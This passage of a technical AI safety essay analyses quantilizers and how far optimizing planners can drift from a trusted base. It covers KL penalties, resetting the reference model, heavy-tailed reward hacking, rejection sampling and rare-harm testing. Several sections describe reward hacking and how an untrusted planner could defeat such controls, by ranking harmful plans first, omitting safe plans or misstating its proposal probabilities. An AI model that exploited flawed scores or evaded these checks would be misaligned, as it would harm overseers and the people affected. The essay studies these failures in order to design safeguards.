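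If the score changes between rounds, the process is no longer equivalent to a single quantilizer, but the bound still holds because each round multiplies a plan's probability by at most 10. The bound also holds when the score is noisy. However, Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) showed in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* that when evaluations are noisy, keeping a top percentage optimizes a quantile of a plan's results instead of their average.

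For example, say plan A always earns 5, while plan B earns 20 with probability 0.15 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3. If the first batch has equal numbers of each, 7.5% of the samples are Bs that earn 20. The top 10% consists of those plus some As, so B's share rises from a half to three quarters. In the next batch, more than 10% of the samples are Bs that earn 20, so they fill the top 10% and A disappears. The planner ends up with the plan that is worse on average because that plan sometimes earns much more. Selection like this would favour reckless plans even if the score were accurate on average.

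The most important assumption is that refitting is exact. Real planners fit some convenient family of distributions to the plans they keep, and the fitted distribution can assign probability to plans that the trusted base never produces. Suppose a plan is just a driving speed. Trusted drivers choose speeds spread evenly between 0 and 70 miles per hour, and the score rises with speed. The planner keeps the top 10% of plans, which lie between 63 and 70. A bell curve fitted to them has a mean of 66.5 and a standard deviation of about 2, so around 4% of the next proposals are above 70. Those score best, so the planner keeps them. After the second refit, the mean is just over 70, and about half of the proposals exceed the trusted drivers' maximum speed.

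γ gives those speeds probability zero, so their density ratio is infinite and no bound of the form K/q exists. Counting rounds wouldn't reveal this, because two rounds with exact refitting would have given K = 100.

Language models usually give every possible text at least a tiny probability, so the ratio between two models' probabilities for the same text is finite. That ratio can still be extremely large for texts to which the trusted model gives almost no probability. A network trained on selected plans will also generalize beyond them, and the selection rule doesn't limit the probability it gives to a plan outside that set.

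### Training on one's own best outputs

Best-of-N can also serve as a training method. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama 2 language model was fine-tuned on best-of-N outputs. If each trained model copied the best-of-N distribution exactly, applying the procedure k times, each time to the newest model, would give the best of N^k draws from the original. With N = 4, ten repetitions would give the best of a little over a million draws. This is the cross-entropy method with a neural network as the fitted distribution.

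Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks different but can end up in the same place. The training rewards the model for high scores and subtracts β times the KL divergence from a *reference model*, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. The distribution that maximizes this objective has a well-known form:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\gamma(a)\,e^{U(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = E_\gamma\!\left[e^{U/\beta}\right].$$

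If scores lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so a policy trained to the exact optimum under a KL penalty has no density ratio above K = e^(1/β). With β = 0.2, K is e⁵, or about 148.

In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues show how a planner of this form can come close to the worst case. Their example is a model that nearly always gives a good answer and very rarely a bad one, with an automated judge that overrates the bad ones. If one answer in a million is bad, a check of 1,000 outputs will almost certainly find none, and the judge will look accurate. But once training has multiplied the odds of a bad answer by a million, half of the outputs are bad.

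Some developers replace the reference model during long training runs. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes doing this with a small reasoning model. As training went on, the KL term increasingly dominated the objective and the updates shrank, so the developers replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the model being trained and restarted the optimizer. They did this several times, usually when validation scores had dropped or stopped improving. Each swap resets the measured divergence to zero, even though the model has already moved away from the original.

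Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive what this does at the optimum. Each new run multiplies by e^(U/β) again, so k runs in a row give

$$\pi_k(a) \;\propto\; \gamma(a)\,e^{kU(a)/\beta},$$

the same as a single run with the penalty weakened to β/k. With β = 0.2 and scores between 0 and 1, one run has K = 148, two have K of about 22,000, and three have K of about 3.3 million. If one trusted plan in a million is harmful, the bound goes from 0.00015 to 0.022 to vacuous.

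Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as a prior and the score as evidence, so that training produces a posterior. On this reading, resetting the reference and training on the same score again counts the same evidence twice.

Resets can work much better than the bound suggests. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, treating a larger reward model's scores as the true scores. With resets, a one-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, against 62.2% with an ordinary KL penalty. Resets also helped in two of the other three set-ups and made almost no difference in the third. A single run with a correspondingly weaker penalty reached a similar training score but a lower true score. Their explanation is that long training between resets settles in regions where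 small changes to the model barely affect the score, and that reward models tend to be more accurate there.

This is decent evidence that resets needn't cause reward hacking. But it concerns average quality on summaries, and it doesn't lower K. A one-in-a-million harm could become a thousand times more common without visibly changing the win rate.

Pass-or-fail scores are an exception to the compounding. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that as β goes to zero, the optimum approaches the base model conditioned on passing. As in the tower game, that is a quantilizer whose q is the pass rate. If the base passes half the time, K is at most 2 however weak the penalty, and resetting the reference can't raise it above 2, because filtering out failures a second time changes nothing. But if the base solves a problem once in a million attempts, K is still a million.

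But this again assumes exact optimization. Dymetman argues that when the model can't represent the filtered distribution exactly, a weaker penalty pushes it towards a few passing outputs. In a toy example with five outputs, three of which pass, weakening the penalty enough makes a distribution that passes 98% of the time score better than one that passes 93% of the time but is much closer to the filtered base. The largest density ratio is 1.9 for the 93% distribution and 4.9 for the 98% one. The gap could be much larger with millions of possible outputs.

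Some recent training has no KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo left it out for tasks with rule-based rewards. *Scaling Up RL* cites several papers that argue for removing it, although NVIDIA kept a very small one (β = 0.0001). Without a penalty, nothing in the objective favours staying near the trusted base, so the objective provides no K. The model may still stay fairly close because training is short or the updates are small, but someone has to establish that separately.

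### Why a small KL divergence isn't enough

Researchers usually report how far training has moved a model as a KL divergence. Like K, this measures how close the planner is to the trusted base, but the two are very different for rare harms, so a small KL divergence can't substitute for K in those cases.

Suppose again that a harmful plan has probability h = 10⁻⁶ under γ. If the density ratio is at most e⁵, the planner's probability of harm is at most

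$$e^5 \times 10^{-6} \approx 0.00015.$$

Now suppose we only know that the KL divergence of π from γ is at most 5 nats (a nat is the unit one gets from natural logarithms). Let x be the planner's probability of harm. The cheapest way to reach x, in terms of KL divergence, is to scale up all harmful plans by the same factor x/h and scale down all harmless ones by the same factor. The divergence is then

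$$x \ln\frac{x}{h} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-h},$$

and setting this equal to 5 gives x ≈ 0.41.

At that point the planner has made every harmful plan about 411,000 times likelier, a log ratio of 12.9. The other 59% of the time it produces a harmless plan, whose log ratio is −0.5. The average log ratio is 5. A KL divergence is an average over what the planner does, so a limit on it still allows an enormous ratio on some plans as long as the ratio is modest on the rest.

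Making the trusted base safer doesn't help much either. This table gives the worst-case probability of harm for each measure of distance when that distance is at most 5 nats. The middle column uses the *Rényi divergence of order 2*, which is the logarithm of the planner's average density ratio. It gives large ratios more weight than KL divergence does.

| Trusted harm rate | Log of largest ratio ≤ 5 | Order-2 Rényi ≤ 5 | KL ≤ 5 |
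|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00015 | 0.012 | 0.41 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00000015 | 0.00039 | 0.27 |

When the base becomes a million times safer, the density-ratio bound becomes a million times smaller, while the KL bound only falls from 80% to 27%. To guarantee a 1% chance of harm from a one-in-a-million base, the KL divergence would have to be under about 0.08 nats, and that leaves nothing for a quantilizer. For comparison, best-of-100 can have a KL divergence of up to 3.6 nats, by a formula that Beirami and colleagues prove is an upper limit. (Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact. With only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, however many draws one takes.)

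KL divergence is therefore the wrong measure for assessing best-of-N. Best-of-148 has a divergence of up to 4 nats, which alone would allow a one-in-three chance of harm. But its density ratio is at most 148, which limits the chance of harm to 0.00015.

The middle column's bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If r is the density ratio, the planner's probability of harm is the average of r under γ, with r set to zero for harmless plans, and this is at most √(E_γ[r²]·h). The logarithm of E_γ[r²] is the order-2 Rényi divergence. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) set out in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises. It approaches KL divergence, which most training uses, as the order goes to 1. As the order goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, which a quantilizer's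 guarantee uses.

Experiments in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) give some support for moving up the scale. The paper compared penalties in five environments where agents exploit a faulty reward. Penalizing chi-squared divergence, which is E_γ[r²] − 1 and so measures the same thing as order 2, often prevented this exploitation better than penalizing KL divergence. Comparing the situations an agent ends up in also worked better than comparing the actions it takes in each one.

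### Losses with no upper limit

In these calculations a harm counts as a loss of 1, so the expected loss can't exceed 1, and a KL divergence close enough to zero forces it down. If some losses are far larger than others, even a KL divergence that small may not limit the expected loss. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for *heavy-tailed* distributions, in which the probability of an extreme value falls off more slowly than any exponential. For any such distribution, there is another with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it and an arbitrarily large average.

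Suppose the probability that a trusted plan's cost exceeds t is 1/t², for t of at least 1. The average cost is then 2, and a cost above a billion has probability 10⁻¹⁸. A planner that raises this probability to one in a million, and leaves everything else in proportion, has an average cost of about 2,000, because costs above a billion average two billion. Its KL divergence from the trusted base is only about 0.00003 nats. If the planner instead puts a probability of one in a billion on costs above a trillion, the average is again about 2,000, but the divergence is roughly 800 times smaller. A density ratio of at most e^0.00003 would keep the average cost to at most about 2.00006.

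There is reason to worry that training would find such a planner when the hidden cost is the amount by which the score overrates a plan, because plans with huge hidden costs can then also have huge scores. Kwa and colleagues point out that these distributions are one of many families that do well on the training objective, and that the training dynamics determine which one training reaches. They think the failure is likely if a developer caps the KL divergence at a fixed value.

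Another of their results applies to quantilizers almost directly. In it, the agent picks at random among plans that score above a threshold, instead of being penalized for KL divergence, and q goes to zero as the threshold rises. Each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the selected plans' average true value falls back to the base distribution's average. This is because a very high score is then most likely due to one enormous error, and we learn nothing about the plan from it. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

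For a quantilizer with a small q, this failure differs from the earlier ones. The K/q bound still holds, but the agent has taken on all the risk the bound allows and gained nothing from it.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice. Without it, the average true value can level off instead of growing as the threshold rises, even if errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. This happens if only mediocre plans have noisy scores, because a high enough threshold then selects mediocre plans whose errors happened to raise their scores.

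They also checked whether real scores have heavy tails. They ran two open reward models on tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a chat model, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They then searched directly for sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best one they found 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those reward models, though the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. It is weaker evidence about agents that act in the world. Financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed, which matters for an agent like the stock trader in Taylor's example. Capping such an agent's score would give the score a light tail, but the agent would then ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

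Zhang and colleagues followed this up by replacing the KL limit with a Rényi limit of order α > 1. For a broad class of heavy tails, a fixed limit of this kind keeps the average reward finite, and they prove that best-of-n is also safe from the severe version of the problem. The optimal rule under their constraint multiplies a plan's base probability by

$$\left(U(a) - t\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

if its score is above a threshold t, and by zero otherwise (up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1). Under a KL limit the multiplier grows exponentially with the score. At order 2 it grows in a straight line. As α goes to infinity the exponent goes to zero, every plan above the threshold gets the same multiplier, and the rule becomes a quantilizer.

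## The view that the planner should search but a trusted distribution should choose

The K/q bound gets weaker as the planner gets stronger, because the quantilizer draws from the planner's proposals. One way to avoid this is to keep the human base distribution γ and use the planner only to rank human-like plans or find them faster. The probability that the agent uses a plan still comes from γ, so the bound is again E_γ[c]/q, without K.

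### The planner as a scorer

The simplest design is the best-of-N procedure from earlier, with N = 1/q. The imitator writes the plans, and the planner only scores them.

The bound for that procedure doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it holds even for an untrusted planner. Suppose one in a million of the imitator's plans is harmful and q = 0.01. Even if the planner deliberately ranked the most harmful plans first, the probability of choosing a harmful plan would be at most 1 in 10,000. But the bound requires the planner to return only a ranking. If it also rewrites the chosen plan, or fills in details that the imitator left open, the agent is no longer carrying out a draw from γ.

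Quantilizing takes about 1/q samples for each plan used. If writing and scoring each sample takes a minute of computing time, choosing one plan takes under two hours at q = 0.01 and nearly two years at q = 0.000001. Sampling in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing time.

Carey tested a related design on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed score. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored for leaning forward. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked human demonstrations by the flawed score, kept the top fraction, and trained an imitator on those. Reinforcement learning on the flawed scores led to exploiting the flaws in all three tasks, and the quantilizers had better true performance in each.

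On the hopping task, keeping only the top 1% of demonstrations worked substantially better than imitating all of them, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theorem's assumption about hidden costs held. The experiments were small, and filtering uses up human data instead of computing time. The hopping task had 3,835 demonstrations, so its top 1% was about 38.

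### Rejection sampling

If good plans are rare under γ, the imitator wastes most of its samples. *Rejection sampling*, a standard statistical method, gets the same distribution from a different source of samples. The planner proposes plans, and a filter accepts each one with a probability that cancels out the planner's bias toward some plans.

Let T be the set of plans that score in the top fraction q of γ, and let M be the largest value of γ(a)/π(a) for any plan in T. The filter discards proposals outside T and accepts a proposal a in T with probability

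$$\frac{\gamma(a)}{M\,\pi(a)}.$$

The chance that the planner proposes a and the filter accepts it is π(a) times this acceptance probability, which equals γ(a)/M. Because π(a) cancels, accepted plans follow γ restricted to T, the same distribution that a quantilizer over γ produces.

Suppose q = 0.01, and the ordinary plans in the top set have a total human probability of 0.0099, while the harmful ones have a total of 0.0001. The planner proposes only plans from the top set, but 90% of its proposals are harmful. For simplicity, all ordinary plans have the same ratio of human to planner probability, and all harmful plans share a different one.

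| | Ordinary plans | Harmful plans |
|---|---|---|
| Human probability | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| Planner's probability | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Human divided by planner | 0.099 | 0.00011 |
| Chance of acceptance | 1 | 0.0011 |
| Accepted, as a share of all proposals | 0.1 | 0.001 |

M is 0.099, so the filter accepts every ordinary plan and about one harmful plan in 900. Accepted plans are harmful 1% of the time, the same rate as if the quantilizer drew from the human base. The filter accepts about 10.1% of proposals, so each accepted plan takes about ten proposals, compared with a hundred samples from the imitator. A quantilizer that drew directly from this planner could easily choose harmful plans 90% of the time.

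The saving depends on the planner proposing ordinary plans often enough. In general, each accepted plan takes M/q proposals. If the planner proposed ordinary plans only once in a million times, M would be 9,900 and each accepted plan would take about 990,000 proposals, far more than sampling the imitator would take.

Worse, the planner may never propose some safe plans, and a filter can't accept plans it never receives. Suppose the planner leaves out most ordinary plans, so that the ordinary plans it does propose have a total human probability of only 0.00099 instead of 0.0099. It still proposes ordinary plans 10% of the time and harmful ones 90% of the time. About 9% of accepted plans are now harmful. If the planner proposes no ordinary plans, every accepted plan is harmful.

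This failure is at least visible, because the acceptance rate falls. Let r be the fraction of proposals that the filter accepts, for whatever M the developers happened to choose (where the formula gives more than 1, the filter just accepts). The chance of proposing and accepting plan a is still at most γ(a)/M, so dividing by r gives

$$P(a \mid \text{accepted}) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{M r}, \qquad E_{\text{accepted}}[c] \le \frac{E_\gamma[c]}{M r}.$$

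If humans make no harmful plans outside the top set, E_γ[c] is 0.0001. With M = 0.099, the original planner has r = 0.101, so Mr is 0.01 and the bound is the usual 1/q times E_γ[c], or 1%. The planner that leaves out most ordinary plans has r = 0.011, which raises the bound to 9%. With no ordinary plans, r is 0.001 and the bound is 100%. Lowering M produces more acceptances but doesn't improve the bound, which depends on the product Mr.

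Wrong probabilities are harder to catch. Suppose the imitator overrates harmful plans a hundredfold and gives them a total probability of 0.01. The filter then accepts about as many harmful plans as ordinary ones, so half of what gets through is harmful. The acceptance rate also doubles to 20%, so putting the true human harm rate into the formula would give an upper bound of 0.5% on the rate of harm. Sampling the same plans directly from the faulty imitator would also give 50%, so the problem isn't specific to rejection sampling, but the guarantee depends on whether anyone can know the trusted probabilities.

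Rejection sampling also needs accurate probabilities from the planner, a problem the scoring design avoids. If the planner understates its probability of proposing harmful plans by a factor of ten, accepted plans are harmful about 9% of the time, and the acceptance rate only rises from 10% to 11%. Many planners can't report the probability of proposing a given plan at all. A language model can give the probability of a particular text, but if it reasons before writing the plan, the plan's probability is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it. A tree search usually doesn't produce such a probability.

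Even if the probabilities are exactly right, rejection sampling only saves computation. If the planner often proposes the once-in-a-billion cure, the filter finds it quickly, but the bound on harm is still as weak as if the agent had picked the best of a billion human plans.

### Search oracles as samplers

Theoretical computer scientists have studied a similar problem with an even more powerful searcher. Suppose a puzzle has many solutions, each easy to check, and a device called an *NP oracle* can determine whether any solution also meets a further easily checked condition. Repeatedly using the oracle to find a solution might produce the same one every time, so the problem is how to use it to get a random one.

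Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in 1986 that an NP oracle is enough for almost uniform sampling, where every solution has very nearly the same probability. They needed a stronger oracle for exact uniformity. Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank (1998) showed in *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle* that an NP oracle is enough for exact uniformity too.

Their method uses a random *hash function*, which sorts all strings of n bits into cells in a way that has nothing to do with which strings are good solutions. If there are at most 2n² solutions, the algorithm uses the oracle to list them all and picks one at random. Otherwise it goes through these steps:

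1. Choose a random hash function, with the number of cells such that every cell contains fewer than 2n² solutions. The oracle can check this. With probability at least 0.9, every cell also contains at least n²/2.
2. Pick a cell at random and list all the solutions in it. The algorithm does this with yes-or-no questions that reveal the solutions one bit at a time.
3. Pick a random whole number from 1 to 2n². If the list has a solution with that number, output it. If the list is too short, report failure and start again.

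The last step makes the result exactly uniform. Each solution's chance is one over the number of cells, times 1/(2n²), whichever cell it is in. Picking a cell and then picking evenly among its solutions would favour solutions in small cells. The procedure is a kind of rejection sampling, so an attempt can fail, but it succeeds at least a quarter of the time when every cell has at least n²/2 solutions.

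An oracle that answers truthfully can't influence which solution the algorithm returns, because the puzzle determines each answer and all the randomness comes from the algorithm. *How to safely use an optimizer* (Simon Fischer, 2024) linked this way of searching, under random hash constraints, to quantilizers.

Giving every bit string the same probability would produce a terrible base, but an imitator, a program that turns random coin flips into a plan, makes it possible to use the human distribution γ instead. A "solution" is then a sequence of n coin flips that makes the imitator write a plan scoring above the threshold. Running a uniformly sampled solution through the imitator gives a sample from the top q of γ. The running time depends on n and hardly at all on q, so the algorithm could sample from the top billionth of human plans without making a billion draws.

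The algorithm's drawback is that it needs an oracle. Software called a SAT solver does a similar job for logical formulas, and *A Scalable and Nearly Uniform Generator of SAT Witnesses* adapts the algorithm of Bellare and colleagues into a practical sampler that spreads its samples more evenly than the best earlier tool for problems of similar size. A language model would be a much bigger problem. If a plan of 1,000 tokens takes 16 random bits per token, n is 16,000 and a cell could hold 500 million plans. The solver would also have to handle the whole network that turns the bits into text.

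A real planner would also miss solutions. The oracle can verify a "yes" with an example, but a "no" has no equally simple check. If the planner overlooks safe plans, the sample is biased towards the plans it does find, which is the missing-plan failure of rejection sampling. The algorithm would then choose fewer cells than it should, as though fewer solutions existed, so someone with an independent estimate of q might notice the problem.

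### Search regularized towards human play

Some existing systems combine search with a human base distribution, although their developers built them for another purpose. The best known play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which everyone reveals their orders simultaneously and players who can't cooperate rarely do well. An agent that learns only by playing against itself may develop conventions that no human shares.

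Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL. It starts from an imitator trained on human games, which they call the *anchor policy*. On each turn, the search applies the KL-penalty formula from reinforcement learning, with the anchor as the reference model, λ in place of β, and the predicted value Q(a) of a move as its score:

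$$\pi(a) \propto \gamma(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

A large λ copies humans, and a small one mostly maximizes.

With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves in Diplomacy about as well as the anchor did and scored 1.4 times as much as the anchor when playing against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without an anchor and predicted human moves better. In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used an ordinary tree search guided by a human imitator. The search beat the imitator in more than 85% of games and predicted human moves slightly better. For chess players rated around 1900, its accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 53.2% for the imitator.

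A later agent, Diplodocus, also used piKL during training. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a 200-game tournament between two versions of Diplodocus and 62 human players. Each game had one agent and six humans, and no talking was allowed. The two versions came first and third on Elo rating, with average scores of 27% and 26%, where an even share would be 14.3%. The margins of error were too wide to show that they were better than the best humans. DORA, an agent trained purely by self-play, averaged 13% and came 32nd out of 43.

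DORA did very well against copies of itself but poorly with people, so the errors in its estimates of a move's value mattered only when its allies were human. Staying near human play protected Diplodocus from those errors, and nobody had to specify the conventions DORA broke. This is some evidence for Taylor's reason for choosing a human base distribution for quantilizers, though it concerns average scores rather than rare disasters.

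It isn't evidence for a bound. Values in Diplomacy lie between 0 and 1, so the density ratio is at most e^(1/λ), which is about 22,000 for λ = 0.1. Diplodocus used λ = 0.0001 on every turn but the first, and the cap is then a number with over 4,000 digits. One can get a tighter limit by looking at actual differences in value. A move worth 0.01 more than the human average can become at most e^(0.01/λ) times likelier:

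| λ | Largest factor for a move worth 0.01 extra |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 22,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

At the settings that won the tournament, the anchor mostly decides between moves of nearly equal value.

In the original piKL agent, the shortlist of moves probably limited the search more than the penalty did. On each turn, the agent considered at most 30 moves, taken from those the human imitator rated most likely, in a game that can have more than 10²⁰ possible moves. It could not play a move outside that list at any penalty setting. Diplodocus instead took its shortlist from a network trained by reinforcement learning, so the planner chose the candidates and the human base influenced the choice only through the very small λ.

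These projects kept the anchor fixed. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which applied the method to the cooperative card game Hanabi, always used the same imitator of human players to keep the agent from drifting from human conventions. As a result, repeated rounds of search and training don't compound as they do when developers reset the reference model. However, a fixed anchor limits each move, and whether that also limits the whole plan is a separate problem.

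*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a language model to imitate the output of piKL search. The resulting agent averaged 23.0% in a pool of Diplomacy agents, ahead of 20.8% for the earlier agent Cicero, with about 1.5% as much training data. Neither agent searched during these games. The human anchor shaped the training targets, but nothing checks the finished network's moves against it, so the formula for π gives no protection if the network generalizes badly to some unusual position.

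### Why a human-likeness bonus isn't enough

Cicero was the first agent to play the full game of Diplomacy, negotiations included, at a human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), entered it in 40 games of an online league, where it averaged 25.8% against its opponents' 12.4% and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. It used piKL to predict the other players. For its own move it took the single option with the highest value of

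$$U(a) + \lambda \log \gamma(a), \qquad \lambda = 0.003.$$

The second term rewards human-like moves. The rule looks like a cautious version of piKL, and it selects the most likely move under piKL's distribution for the same values and λ. But piKL samples a move from that distribution, whereas Cicero always chose the most likely one. Carey's objection to weighted sums of optimization and imitation applies to this kind of rule.

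Suppose there are a million possible plans, and humans are equally likely to pick any of them. One is a disaster that happens to score slightly higher than the rest. All the plans get the same bonus, so the agent picks the disaster every time, whatever the value of λ. Humans would pick it once in a million times, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would pick it once in 10,000.

The bonus can also fail for unusual plans. With Cicero's λ, a move that humans make one time in a million gets a bonus only 0.04 lower than a move they make half the time. If the agent overestimates the rare move's value by slightly more than that, it plays the move every time the position comes up, which gives the move a density ratio of a million.

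Carey's unlimited loss requires a plan with zero probability under the base. With a finite list of plans and scores between 0 and 1, there is a limit of sorts. The winning plan must have a human probability of at least e^(−1/λ) times that of the most common human plan, or the common plan would have beaten it. So if p is the probability of the most common plan, the density ratio is at most

$$\frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{p}.$$

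For a single move in a board game, p might be 0.1, and with λ = 0.1 the ratio is then at most about 220,000. But if a plan has 1,000 words and no word has more than an even chance of coming next, p is below 10⁻³⁰⁰ and the limit is too large to be useful. Sampling from piKL's distribution instead of taking its most likely option removes p from the limit, so the ratio is at most e^(1/λ) however long the plans are.

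Carey also mentions the robotics planner in Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch's *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models* (2017) as an independent rediscovery of quantilization. They trained one network to predict how a simulated robot arm would move, then searched for actions that the network predicted would do well. Without further limits, such a search finds actions unlike any in the training data, where the predictions are wrong. With simpler prediction models, the search exploited errors such as predicting that an object would move without being touched, or that the arm would pass through it.

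To fix this, they added a second network, the *latent action prior*, which turns a short code into a sequence of actions resembling those in the training data. The planner searches over codes instead of actions. With this prior, the arm's real performance at pushing an object closely matched the prediction, and the planner did better than all the alternatives they tested.

The motive is the same as Taylor's, to keep the planner near the data because the score is reliable only there. But "rediscovery" seems too strong. The planner improves the code step by step until the predicted reward stops rising, then uses the result. It has no 1/q bound because it doesn't pick at random from a top fraction and its objective doesn't penalize very unlikely codes. The base also consists of smooth random movements instead of human behavior. The random movements were safe to learn from because the arm was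 simulated and the prediction network was accurate for them.

Some newer planners give the prior even less control. In *Exploring Temporal Context-Aware Physical Grounding in Latent World Models* (2026), a learned prior supplies some of the candidate actions for a cross-entropy search. The search then uses the candidates that score well to guide further rounds of sampling from a Gaussian. As in the driving example, those later rounds can move outside the range of the data, because the prior helps start the search but doesn't constrain it afterward.

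## The view that the planner can be trusted once its harm rate is measured

The theorem requires E_π[c], the average harm of the planner's proposals, to be low, but the evidence for this can come from any source. A new planner lacks the long record that supports trust in human behaviour, but its developers could build a record by drawing many proposals and checking how they turn out. Jeremy Gillen, who has worked on how to choose q, suggests that the base could be an imitator of humans or any other distribution of policies whose outcomes people can evaluate. If testing shows that the planner's average harm is low, the original bound of E_π[c]/q applies to its proposals, without the factor K or an imitator.

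### How many tests a bound takes

Suppose evaluators check n randomly drawn proposals and find no harmful ones. A planner with a true harm rate of h passes this test with probability (1 − h)^n, which is close to e^(−hn). If h is 3/n, that probability is about 5%. A clean test therefore supports a harm rate of at most about 3/n at 95% confidence (the "rule of three"), meaning that a planner with a higher rate would fail the test at least 95% of the time.

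Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, tested a safety method on 30 image prompts and got no unsafe outputs. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 10% on the rate of unsafe outputs. They report 12% because their interval is two-sided and allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

To guarantee that a quantilizer stays within an acceptable harm rate, the planner's own harm rate must be at most q times that rate. For a limit of one harm in 10,000 uses, the planner's harm rate must therefore be at most q/10,000.

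| q | Highest acceptable harm rate for the planner | Clean proposals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

The planner can still pass the test if a few of its proposals are harmful, but each harmful one found increases the number of proposals that must be tested. With q = 0.01, that number rises from 3 million if none are harmful to about 4.7 million if one is and about 6.3 million if two are.

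Evaluators could instead test only the plans that the quantilizer picks. They would then need 30,000 clean results, whatever the value of q. At ten minutes per evaluation, 30,000 would take one person about two and a half working years, while 3 million would take 250 years. The planner would still have to write about 3 million proposals, because a quantilizer with q = 0.01 draws around 100 for each one it picks.

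The larger test does have the advantage that a low harm rate for the planner gives a bound that holds for every score, because the 1/q bound allows for the worst possible ranking of the proposals. A clean test of the quantilizer's picks covers only the score it used. If the developers later correct a mistake in the score, the quantilizer will favour different plans, and evaluators will need another 30,000 results. After a hundred such changes, the two approaches will have required the same number of results.

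This advantage depends on the planner staying the same when the score changes. A planner that searches for high-scoring plans will propose different ones under a new score, and then even the test of 3 million no longer applies. Strong planners usually work this way, so testing the quantilizer's picks will often be the better choice.

One harm in 10,000 uses may also be too many. An agent that runs 10,000 times at that rate has a 63% chance of doing harm at least once. To keep the chance of any harm over a million uses below 1%, the rate must be at most about one in 100 million. Evaluators would need 300 million harmless results to show that the rate is that low, even if they tested only the quantilizer's picks.

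Counting harms also leaves out their size. If one proposal in 10 million causes a loss of a billion, that adds 100 to the average cost, and a test of 3 million proposals would miss it about three times in four. A test that finds no harm can put an upper bound on E_π[c] only if there is a known limit on how bad a single plan can be.

### Extrapolating from smaller tests

A single yes-or-no test will rarely distinguish a planner that proposes harm once in a thousand attempts at a task from one that does so once in a billion, because both will almost certainly pass. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the underlying probabilities to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test itself.

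For each request in a test set, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is giving one particular harmful answer, they can calculate this chance exactly from the model's output probabilities, even when it is one in a billion. They then extrapolate the trend in the ten highest probabilities to a larger number of requests.

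The trend comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many random quantities. If p is the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests, −log p should shrink by the same factor each time the set grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10^(−2.67), or about 0.002, for 10,000 requests and 10^(−1.78), or about 0.017, for 100,000. A behaviour that would almost certainly not appear in a test of 100 requests would have about a one-in-60 chance of appearing on the worst of 100,000.

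Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was around a factor of 50, so some must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

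This is impressive for such small samples, but a forecast that is too low a third of the time isn't an upper bound. A planner also has many possible harmful plans for any task, and nobody can add up all their probabilities, so evaluators would have to draw many proposals per task and count the harmful ones. Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment of this kind, with 100 or more answers to each request. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

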